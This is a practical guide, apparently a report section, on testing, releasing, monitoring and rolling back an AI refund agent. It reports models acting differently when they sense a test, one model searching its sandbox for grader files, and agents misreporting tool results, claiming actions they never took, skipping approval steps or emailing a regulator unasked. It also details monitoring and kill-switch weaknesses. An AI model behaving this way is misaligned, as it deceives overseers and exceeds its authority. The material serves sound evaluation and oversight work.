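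Discarding the sessions in which the model remarks that it is being tested doesn't solve this. Suppose the refund agent, with its original numbers, runs 1,000 test sessions. The model treats 600 as tests but says so in only 300. If the team discards those 300, the remaining 700 include 300 that the model treats as tests without saying so and 400 that it treats as real. The failure rate across those 700 will be 2.5%, which is closer to 3.8% than 1.9% is, but still well below it.

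The shop can roughly estimate how much f_T and f_R differ by experimenting on the agent itself. It could run several hundred claims twice each in the same sandbox, once with the ordinary prompt and once with an added line saying that the session is a graded test. If the true rates are 4% and 0.5%, about 300 claims per version would give a good chance of detecting the difference. Because any added sentence can change an answer, the shop should also run a third version with a neutral note of the same length. An explicit line may affect the model more than a suspicion it forms by itself, so the result can warn of a difference but shouldn't be used as a correction factor.

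If the versions differ, the shop can put high and low guesses for q_T and q_D into the formula and see whether its decision would change. If the agent would be acceptable at every plausible failure rate, the shop doesn't need an exact estimate.

### Reflection's comparison for Beam

Developers have begun to report how often their models say they are being tested. A recent example is Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model for coding and agent work. Reflection used another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to search Beam's reasoning and final answers for statements that Beam was being tested. The company compared how often these statements appeared in its own safety evaluations and on "deployment" prompts, to gauge whether the evaluations seemed artificial.

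The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Reflection had expected Beam to make more remarks there, because Beam sometimes wrote that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Such remarks could help a model resist a jailbreak, and they aren't quite the same as recognising a test, since real users attempt jailbreaks too.

The comparison is somewhat indirect because the deployment prompts came from WildChat's ChatGPT conversations of 2023 and 2024, not from people using Beam. They provide little evidence about long tasks that use tools, which Beam was built for and which one of Reflection's safety evaluations covers.

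Reflection acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Its report also describes a DNA design test in which Beam searched its sandbox for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers, but found nothing that helped. A model can evidently look for a grader in one test while rarely mentioning tests in others, so a team should check the agent's actions as well as its words for signs that it recognised a test.

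Reflection is also collecting evidence from real work. Beam runs a vending business in the company's New York office, where it sets prices, finds suppliers and talks to employees. Andon Labs, Reflection's partner in the trial, caps spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. It plans to turn selected moments from the trial into environments that researchers can replay many times. The trial is still under way. The employees know they are dealing with an AI agent, so they may not behave like ordinary customers.

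### Rebuilding tests from real sessions

A team can avoid much of the problem by building its tests from conversations that customers have already had. OpenAI described an early version of this in December 2025, under the name "production evaluations", and Williams and colleagues later tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model.
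2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misconduct, and count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

The user's messages in a replayed conversation are real, so they contain few of the clues found in an invented scenario. Williams and colleagues compared replayed GPT-5.2 conversations with real ones on three measures of evaluation awareness, and the rates were always within a factor of 2.6. The gap was far larger for traditional alignment tests. GPT-5.2 wrote about being in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of these tests, compared with 0.018% of production samples. In the formula, replaying real conversations brings q_T close to q_D, so the error should be small even if nobody knows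 f_T or f_R.

#### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misconduct. It finalised the forecasts used in the main analysis after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results.

The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done in 198 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 207. GPT-5.2's rate had been only 65, so the replays had detected a large change. The forecast was badly wrong for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. The team predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2.

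Across the GPT-5 releases, when the rate of a type of misconduct changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For types that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%. The older tests were deliberately unrepresentative because they used prompts that had previously caused misconduct.

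The method did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave just like GPT-5.2. The replays were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. In the 11 categories where behaviour had changed substantially, they were more accurate in 8. A team probably most needs a forecast for categories like these, although it can't know beforehand which they will be.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and production systems. The age of the conversations mattered less. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. A replay's configuration therefore needs to be compared with the production configuration, as in any other test.

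#### Tool results that reveal a replay

An agent's session is harder to replay than a chat because the new agent may use its tools differently from the old one. If it asks for a record that the old agent never opened, the log won't contain the reply. Testers can invent one, but it can look fake, and they shouldn't let an untested agent use the live system to get a real one.

OpenAI studied this with about 120,000 sessions in which its own employees had used Codex, its coding agent. A language model wrote the missing tool replies, and another model tried to tell real endings from simulated ones. At first it chose the simulated ending as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the team gave the simulator four aids:

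- the original session, so that it could repeat the old reply to an identical request
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time
- a searchable collection of past tool requests and replies
- read-only access to some network services

The refund shop could do much the same. If the new agent looks up the same order as the old one, the simulator returns the old record. That record has to date from the time of the claim, because today's version might show that the shop has already paid the refund, which would reveal the answer and might make the agent suspicious. After the agent issues a simulated refund, the next lookup has to show it.

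The 49.5% figure came from a judge that compared the final part of each session, and may not apply to another company's tools. A team should also judge whole sessions, because small contradictions can accumulate over dozens of tool calls.

#### Privacy

Replaying real sessions uses what customers wrote for a purpose they may not have expected. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people who had allowed it to use their data for improving models, and automatically removed identifying information first. For its ChatGPT study, it left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others, so the forecasts best describe the remaining conversations. If business customers use an agent for riskier work, a test without their sessions could miss the failures that matter most to them.

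Removing personal details can also give the model a new clue that it is being tested, such as a customer called "[NAME]". The shop should use realistic replacements and keep them consistent throughout a session. It should also limit who can read the replays, because a story about a broken wheelchair and a hospital visit may identify someone even without a name.

Outside researchers rarely have access to private logs. Williams and colleagues tried the public WildChat dataset as a substitute, since its users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison of chat models, but they didn't test whether public data would work as well for agents.

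### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Some situations don't appear in any log, so testers have to invent them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to make such scenarios less artificial. It uses Petri, the testing tool that AISI had also adapted.

In the first technique, called critique refinement, the model running the test drafts its next message or tool reply. A separate copy of the model under test criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The tester model revises the draft, and another copy of the model under test chooses the more realistic version. At every turn, the strongest setting put each of four drafts through this process twice, then picked the best. This used about as much compute as extending an ordinary test from 30 turns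 to 235.

The researchers then showed the model under test pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A perfectly realistic test would win about half the time:

| Model under test | Ordinary test wins | Refined test wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

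Every model rated the refined tests as more realistic, but none came close to 50%. Part of the improvement may be specific to this measurement, because copies of the same model helped write the tests and then judged them. Remarks about being tested also became less frequent, which is some independent evidence of improvement, though GPT-5.5 made very few to begin with.

The second technique puts the model under test inside a real coding harness, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool descriptions match those in actual use. In coding tests, this raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%. Using both techniques worked better than using either alone.

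#### A more realistic test is also a different test

After refinement, misconduct scores rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. Refinement had also changed the tasks. Harmful requests became subtler and arrived more gradually, and the sessions became longer. The higher scores therefore do not by themselves show that the three models had been behaving well only because they recognised the tests.

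Ahlqvist and colleagues think these changes explain much of the result. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5's misconduct came largely from drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic versions gave it someone to consult, and it raised its concerns with that person instead. Opus 4.8 did worse partly because longer jobs gave it more chances to report actions it hadn't performed or to skip approval steps. A refund shop would most want to find these failures, and a short test might never have revealed them.

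Refinement lowers q_T but can also change f_T and f_R. To separate these effects, the shop would have to keep the claim the same and change only its surroundings, such as the customer's history or the format of tool replies. It should also check that the scenario still tests what it was meant to. Refined tests drifted from their original instructions, most of all with GPT-5.5, which took the test's purpose into account in its criticisms only 9% of the time.

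The researchers found more misconduct when they used the extra computing to run longer tests with several alternative branches, and picked the worst branch, than when they used it for refinement. Longer, branching tests suit a team looking for any serious fault, but a team that wants to know how the agent normally behaves has more reason to use the extra computing to make tests more realistic.

### Changing a model's activations

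Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition of a test without changing the test. As the model works, they push its activations towards "real use", along a direction like the one Heidari and colleagues found. If the model then behaves worse, recognising the test may have been improving its results.

Pushing a model's activations towards deployment has worked on a model built to test the method. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it thought it was being evaluated. Pushing its activations this way made it add fewer type hints. The researchers could tell that the method was working because they already knew what the model did differently in tests, which nobody knows in advance about an ordinary model.

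Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Hobbhahn, the company suppressed several internal features that had become stronger during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn says this is consistent with Sonnet 4.5 behaving better because it recognised tests, but that questions about causation remain.

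A refund agent needs to notice fake or suspicious content, since some customers will send forged receipts. If engineers suppress the feature it uses to do this, the agent may approve more bad claims because it has become worse at spotting fraud, even if recognising tests never affected its decisions. Engineers can check for this by giving the altered agent plainly forged receipts that it normally catches. They should also try random directions of the same strength to see whether any disturbance has the same effect.

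Strong interventions can damage a model's output, as Heidari and colleagues saw with Qwen3-32B. The altered model is also not the one customers will use. A failure rate from such an experiment shouldn't go into a release report as an estimate of real behaviour, but a large change from the ordinary test result is a good reason to distrust that result.

### Harms that are too rare for the logs

Rebuilding tests from real sessions works best for common failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

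The refund shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent sends a very large payment to a fraudster once in every 50,000 sessions. At 2,000 sessions a day, this would happen about every 25 days. The shop would need to replay about 150,000 sessions, or 75 days of records, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The shop can reduce the work by replaying only the sessions where the failure is possible. If only claims over $100 are at risk, and these make up one session in 20, it needs to replay about 7,500 of them. It then divides the failure rate by 20 to estimate the rate across all sessions. This avoids most of the computing, but collecting 7,500 such claims would still take 75 days. The estimate also depends on the shop being right about which claims are risky.

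More records of past sessions won't show how the new version uses an ability the old one lacked, such as changing a customer's bank details. The shop has to invent cases that involve the new ability and accept that the model may recognise some of them as tests. These tests can show that a failure is possible but give little idea of how often it will happen, so the approval step and payment limits have to work even if the estimate is wrong.

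## Releasing in stages, monitoring and rolling back

Even after careful testing, the refund shop can only estimate how often its new agent will fail. It can limit the damage from a bad estimate by giving the new version to a few customers first, checking every refund, and keeping a quick way to return to the old version.

Brooker (2022) points out that a gradual release reduces the number of people a fault reaches without making the fault less likely. This works only if someone is looking for trouble and waits long enough between steps for it to appear.

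### Who approves the release

Somebody has to approve every difference between the tested and shipped manifests, and it shouldn't be the engineer who made the change. In the refund shop, the head of payments could approve the live key and the refund code, and whoever handles fraud could approve any change to the $100 approval step. Each approver records a reason and the evidence for it. Each approval covers one manifest, identified by its hash, so any later edit to the manifest cancels the approval.

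AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends the same review for a prompt change as for a code change.

This could be too slow in an emergency. A sensible exception is to let one on-call engineer reduce what the agent can do without asking anyone, for example by switching off refunds. A change that gives the agent more power, including switching refunds back on, should still need a second person.

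### Increasing the traffic

A canary release sends a small share of traffic to a new version before everyone gets it. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls that share the canary and the rest the control, and recommends comparing the two over the same period. Comparing this week's figures with last week's is riskier because the traffic itself may have changed. A shop's customers, for example, make different claims after Christmas than before it.

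The shop needs separate figures for each version. In Google's example, a canary with 5% of the traffic fails on 20% of its requests, which raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point and could easily pass for ordinary variation. Google also strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because the effects of two can mix.

The shop should choose canary customers at random and keep each customer on one version for the whole claim. If the canary promised a refund and the old version paid it, the figures for both would be wrong. Restate's *Dealing with versioning in long-running agents* similarly recommends that any agent that works over many steps finish each run on the version it started with.

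Large companies can move through the stages quickly. According to an Amazon article quoted in Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, a typical release waits at least one hour after reaching a single server or its equivalent, and at least 12 hours after reaching the first region. Amazon also waits for a minimum number of requests, such as 100. A 1% canary at the refund shop would get 20 sessions a day, so it would handle only about ten in 12 hours and take five days to reach 100.

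AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* suggests starting agents at 5–10% of traffic. The shop could use these stages:

| Share of traffic | Sessions a day | Minimum time | Total sessions in the stage | Faults with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 3 days | 300 | 1 in 100 or more common |
| 25% | 500 | 6 days | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 or more common |
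| 100%, with extra monitoring | 2,000 | 15 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 or more common |

Before the release, the shop should write down what would make it stop the increase, such as a clear rise in bad payments compared with the control. If employees reviewed all 300 sessions in the first stage, they would have more than an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 8%, assuming the shop already knew the old rate well. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would take about 3,200 sessions, more than most shops could review by hand.

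The shop should also set an absolute limit, because a fault in a shared part, such as the order database, could make both versions worse at once without showing up in the comparison.

The shop could limit the first stage to claims under $100, where a mistake costs less, but it would learn nothing about the approval step and would then need a separate small stage for larger claims. Larger claims make up only one session in 20, so even a 5% canary of all traffic would include about five a day.

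### Releasing configuration the same way

New settings can do as much damage as new code, as Cloudflare found when switching off its test tool caused an outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the changes it made after that outage and the one before it. The main change is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. Engineers can use it for a data file or a single flag. Most of Cloudflare's internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

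Cloudflare releases updates in stages to Workers, its service for running customers' programs. It updates the servers that handle free customers first and the most critical groups more slowly. Cloudflare started more than 50 of these releases in one week, so staged releases can be frequent. But it has enough traffic to detect many faults quickly, while the refund shop would need weeks to complete its stages.

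Cloudflare has also adopted a rule it calls "fail stale". If a server can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. The same rule would suit an agent whose new prompt file is damaged, as long as the old prompt still matches the agent's tools.

Automatic rollback depends on which health measures the system monitors. A broken website produces error pages, but a mock refund tool returns "success" every time, so a system that monitored only errors would not roll back the release.

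### What a canary can miss

Suppose the new agent sends a refund twice in one session out of 10,000. The shop would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once:

```
chance of seeing it = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n
95% chance when n   ≈ 30,000
1% canary           = 20 sessions a day    → 1,500 days, about 4 years
full traffic        = 2,000 sessions a day → 15 days
```

No shop will run a canary for four years, but with full traffic the fault would occur about every five days. Even then, one double refund among 10,000 sessions would barely change the averages, and the customer who received it might not mention it.

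A canary can also miss a very common fault if the harm appears late. If the mock refund tool shipped, all 300 customers in the first stage could get a false message. Refunds can take five days, so none of them would have reason to complain before the three-day stage ended.

Other faults grow after the canary has ended. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one from August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic normally releases to small canary groups first, but it says its evaluations didn't capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

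Canary releases are still worth using. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an older estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases could prevent a quarter of its incidents, which leaves other checks to deal with the rest.

### Four checks on the live agent

A check on every refund can catch a double payment the first time it happens, because it doesn't have to detect a change in an average. The shop needs one check of this kind and three others that look for test parts, wrong settings or mistaken beliefs:

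| Check | Owner | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported refunds against the payment ledger | Payments team | One mismatch after 30 minutes | An employee settles the claim |
| | | Three in an hour | Switch off refunds |
| Live configuration against the release manifest | Release engineer | One unapproved difference | Take the server out of service if a tool, key or safeguard differs; otherwise correct it within an hour |
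| Test keys and mock replies | On-call engineer | One | Switch off refunds |
| Remarks that the session is a test | Head of testing | One before a payment | Hold the payment for an employee |
| | | Three in a day | Stop the rollout and look for the cause |

These thresholds are starting points for the invented shop. A business with larger payments might switch off refunds after one mismatch.

#### Compare reported refunds with the payment ledger

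The harness records a claim number whenever the agent tells a customer that a refund has gone out. A script then looks for exactly one payment with that number, for the right order and amount, in the payment company's own ledger. The ledger should show the refund long before the money reaches the customer. If a 5% canary had a mock refund tool, the script would find about four missing payments an hour. The shop would probably switch off refunds within a few hours instead of waiting five days for complaints.

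The script should also go through the ledger and look for payments that no session accounts for. Comparing daily totals isn't enough, because a missing $40 refund and a duplicate $40 refund cancel out.

The agent may promise money in a message without calling the refund tool. The shop can have another model search the agent's messages for such promises, though it will sometimes misread them. The ledger also can't show whether a customer deserved the refund, so employees still need to approve large claims and review a sample of small ones.

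#### Compare the live configuration with the manifest

A live agent's settings can change after release. AWS cites a safeguard flag that someone changed during an incident and an experimental setting that nobody reversed. It recommends comparing snapshots of each environment on a schedule, because small differences can build up over months.

The shop could run the comparison every hour and after every change. The script has to check every server, because one bad server out of eight was enough to ruin Knight Capital. Two manifests are valid during a canary release, so the script compares each server with the manifest meant for that server.

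AWS also suggests correcting some differences automatically, but this can undo an emergency repair that the manifest doesn't include yet. An engineer who makes such a repair should record it as a temporary exception with an expiry time, and the script should leave it alone until then.

#### Look for test keys and mock replies

The start-up check looks for test parts before the agent begins work, but a tool could later connect to a mock server at a different address. The team can put an unusual marker in every mock reply and have the live harness search all tool replies for it. The harness should also check which payment key it is about to use. A live refund should never involve a mock reply or a test key, so one confirmed case is enough reason to stop refunds.

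The search should cover tool replies but not customers' messages, because otherwise anyone who learned the marker could stop the shop's refunds by typing it. The search will miss a mock that has no marker, but the ledger comparison should catch it because the payment won't appear in the ledger.

#### Review sessions in which the agent mentions a test

In the live shop, a remark such as "this customer is probably part of an evaluation" is almost always wrong. If the agent makes such a remark just before a payment, the harness can hold the payment until an employee reviews the remark.

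At the 0.018% rate that OpenAI found for GPT-5.2 in real use, the shop would see about one of these remarks every three days, and three in a day would happen by chance about twice a year. The shop's own model may have a different rate, so the shop should measure it during the first stages and adjust the threshold. It should also exclude unrelated phrases such as "test the kettle again" from the count.

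A day without remarks proves little, but the other three checks don't depend on anything the agent writes about its situation.

### False alarms

Suppose one refund in 1,000 reaches the ledger late and triggers a false alarm, and the double refund happens once in 10,000. The shop will get about two false alarms a day and a real one every five days, so only one alarm in 11 will be real.

This is tolerable if each alarm takes an employee a few minutes, but not if every alarm stops all refunds, so for that the shop needs the higher threshold of three mismatches in an hour. If the late payments were unrelated, they would reach that threshold less than once a year. In practice, several will often be late together because the payment company is slow, and pausing refunds may then be reasonable anyway.

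Google warns that operators may ignore or switch off a canary check that raises too many false alarms. Knight's 97 unread emails are an extreme case of warnings that nobody was responsible for acting on. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* suggests setting quality thresholds near an agent's current performance and tightening them as its record improves. Meta's podcast *Trust But Canary* (2026) describes how the company uses machine learning to reduce the number of unhelpful alerts.

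Each alarm also needs a deadline and a default action if the deadline passes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), OpenAI's staff pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The refund agent handles about 42 sessions in that time. The same rule would work for the shop's more serious alarms, because if nobody answered a message, the agent would be paused instead of making payments for another night.

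Reading everything an agent writes can take a lot of computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it covers. The ledger and configuration checks are ordinary database work and should cost the shop very little.

### Testing the kill switch

The refund agent's kill switch should stop only payments, so the agent can still accept claims and send the holding message. The switch should work outside the agent and its harness, for example by disabling the live payment key at the payment company. It will then work even if the harness has crashed or the agent keeps calling the tool.

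OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the company's monitoring service may flag an action only after it is complete. If an alert's record says a request is paused, OpenAI has registered a block, but the work may not have stopped. Some types of request trigger alerts but no automatic stop, and the service doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface. A team that relied on the service without reading these conditions could have no working way to stop its agent.

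A test should therefore look for payments, not for a message on a screen. The shop can do it in five steps during a quiet hour:

1. Employees make several small, genuine purchases and claim refunds for them, so that real payments are at different stages.
2. The on-call engineer, who shouldn't be the person who built the switch, turns refunds off.
3. The payments team finds the last refund in the ledger and measures how long after the switch it went out.
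4. Employees confirm that the remaining claims are in their queue and that customers received the holding message.
5. A second person approves turning refunds back on, and the team checks that no claim is paid twice.

The third step may reveal a queue of payments that the switch doesn't affect, or a retry program with its own key. The last step matters because a backlog can cause the same request to be sent again when service returns.

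The engineer should also try the switch without the shop's usual login system. Cloudflare found that an outage of its own products could lock its engineers out of the tools they needed to end it. The company created backup access for 18 important services and rehearsed with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

While refunds are off, employees have to handle the claims. If each takes five minutes, 2,000 claims a day need about 167 hours of work, or 21 people working eight hours each. The shop probably doesn't have that many people, so it should decide beforehand which claims to handle first and how long the rest can wait.

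Banks seem to be short of such plans too. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off Bank AI*, about 72% of 230 US banking professionals named either kill switches or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. The headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* overstates this result. The article also quotes the consultant Sumeet Chabria as saying that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control".

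### Rolling back the whole agent

After stopping the payments, the shop can restore an earlier version. Restoring only the old prompt is simpler, but it creates a combination of old and new parts that nobody has tested. tianpan.co's *The Rollback That Couldn't* (2026) describes how this could make a refund agent worse. The old prompt refers to a tool called lookup_order, which another team has since renamed. The agent's memory also contains customer preferences in a new format, and with the old prompt, the agent treats them as instructions from the user.

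The shop should restore everything in the old manifest together, including the prompt, tools, flags, permissions, safeguards and model version. It can do this only if the old parts still exist. DigitalOcean, which hosts agents for other companies, allows a rollback only while the earlier version's knowledge bases, tool connections and safeguards remain available. The shop should also confirm that its model provider still offers the old model.

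AWS recommends naming a known-good version to roll back to in advance, because the previous version may be only an hour old and just as faulty. It aims to restore an agent's behaviour in under five minutes, during which the refund agent would handle about seven sessions.

#### Data from the newer version

A rollback doesn't restore the agent's stored data. Suppose the new version marks claims "UNKNOWN" when it can't tell whether the payment company has paid them. If the old version doesn't recognise that status, it may treat those claims as unpaid and pay some of them twice.

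Amazon avoids this kind of problem by making the change in two releases, which AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* calls "Prepare" and "Activate". For the shop, the first release would be able to read "UNKNOWN" but would never write it. A few days later, after checking that every server has the first release, the shop would deploy the second, which lets the agent write "UNKNOWN". The shop could then undo the second release and still read the claims, but it couldn't safely undo the first while any claim was still marked "UNKNOWN".

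Amazon tests such changes by putting the new version on about half of its test servers, then on all of them, and then rolling back. At the halfway stage, the old and new versions run side by side and must read each other's data. Engineers on Amazon's DynamoDB database deliberately roll back the software before every deployment because the restored system may differ from the one they started with, according to a paper on DynamoDB quoted by Willison (2022).

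#### Sessions already under way

Letting every session finish on its original version works well for an upgrade but can be dangerous when that version is faulty. If the fault could move money, the harness should close the open sessions and send their claims to employees. For a harmless fault, such as overlong messages, the sessions can finish.

After the rollback, the shop should run the same four checks on the restored version, because an old release can have faults of its own. AWS also suggests considering a rollback in other environments that may have the fault but show no harm yet. In 2025, Anthropic similarly reversed a change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it couldn't reproduce the bug in that model.

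### Actions the agent has already taken

Rolling back the agent doesn't recover a payment or withdraw a message. The shop should save the tool calls, claim records and payment records before correcting anything, because corrections will change them. It shouldn't ask the agent to fix its own mistakes, and it should turn off automatic retries for the affected claims.

The ledger then gives employees a list to work through. If the agent promised a refund and sent nothing, an employee pays it, using the original claim number to avoid a duplicate. A double payment is harder to fix, because the customer may have spent the money. The shop may decide that recovering $30 isn't worth the trouble, but it should ask about a large amount. If the agent skipped approval, an employee reviews the claim as if it were new. Most of these payments may be correct, so reversing them all would punish honest customers.

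The shop should contact the people affected without waiting for complaints. With the mock tool, up to 300 customers would otherwise keep waiting for money that wasn't coming.

### Searching past logs for the same fault

The first case someone notices may not be the first that happened. After OpenAI's July 2026 incident, US Representative Greg Casar noted in a letter to the company that METR still listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question. Anthropic missed an incident in its first review of its own past runs and found it later.

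A search should start with the earliest manifest that contains the faulty part and cover every version since. It should look for what the agent did, such as making two payments for one claim, because the agent may have described the same mistake in many ways. Before trusting the search, the team confirms that it finds the known case and a few invented ones with different wording.

Employees should also read some sessions that the search didn't select. If they read 300 at random and find no missed case, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unselected sessions contain one. That could still be up to 20 sessions a day, so finding a rare fault takes a precise search as well as a sample.

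To investigate a fault, engineers need records and permission to read them. Anthropic's privacy rules made its 2025 faults harder to investigate because they limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The shop can store claim numbers, tool calls and configuration hashes separately from customers' messages, so that engineers can read the records without seeing the messages. It shouldn't rely on its model provider to keep these records. OpenAI says its alerts don't provide a complete audit history.

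### Release checklist

A reviewer should be able to open the evidence for every item without having to ask the engineers who built the agent.

| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The team compared the tested and shipped agents | Both manifests, with a decision on every difference |
| The right people approved the release | Names, dates and reasons, attached to the shipped manifest's hash |
| The build contains no test parts | A list of its files, and a log of the start-up check rejecting a mock that someone added on purpose |
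| The test sandbox matched its prompt | A dated result for each factual statement, and failed connection attempts from every machine |
| The team measured evaluation awareness | Sorting scores and counts of remarks, with the number of transcripts |
| The expected failure rate is acceptable | High and low estimates for real use, and the limit the shop set beforehand |
| The rollout has stopping rules | The share, minimum sessions and stop conditions for each stage, dated before release |
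| Reported refunds match real ones | One full day of matched claims, with an explanation for every mismatch |
| All four live checks work | An alert from a deliberate fault for each check, with the owner's name and response time |
| The kill switch stops payments | The ledger from a test in the last three months, showing the last refund after the switch |
| Employees can take over | A staffing plan, and the number of claims they completed during the test |
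| The whole agent can roll back | A timed rehearsal, the restored manifest's hash, and proof that the old version reads new records |
| The shop can find and repair past mistakes | A log search that finds a known case, and a written procedure for unpaid, double and unapproved refunds |
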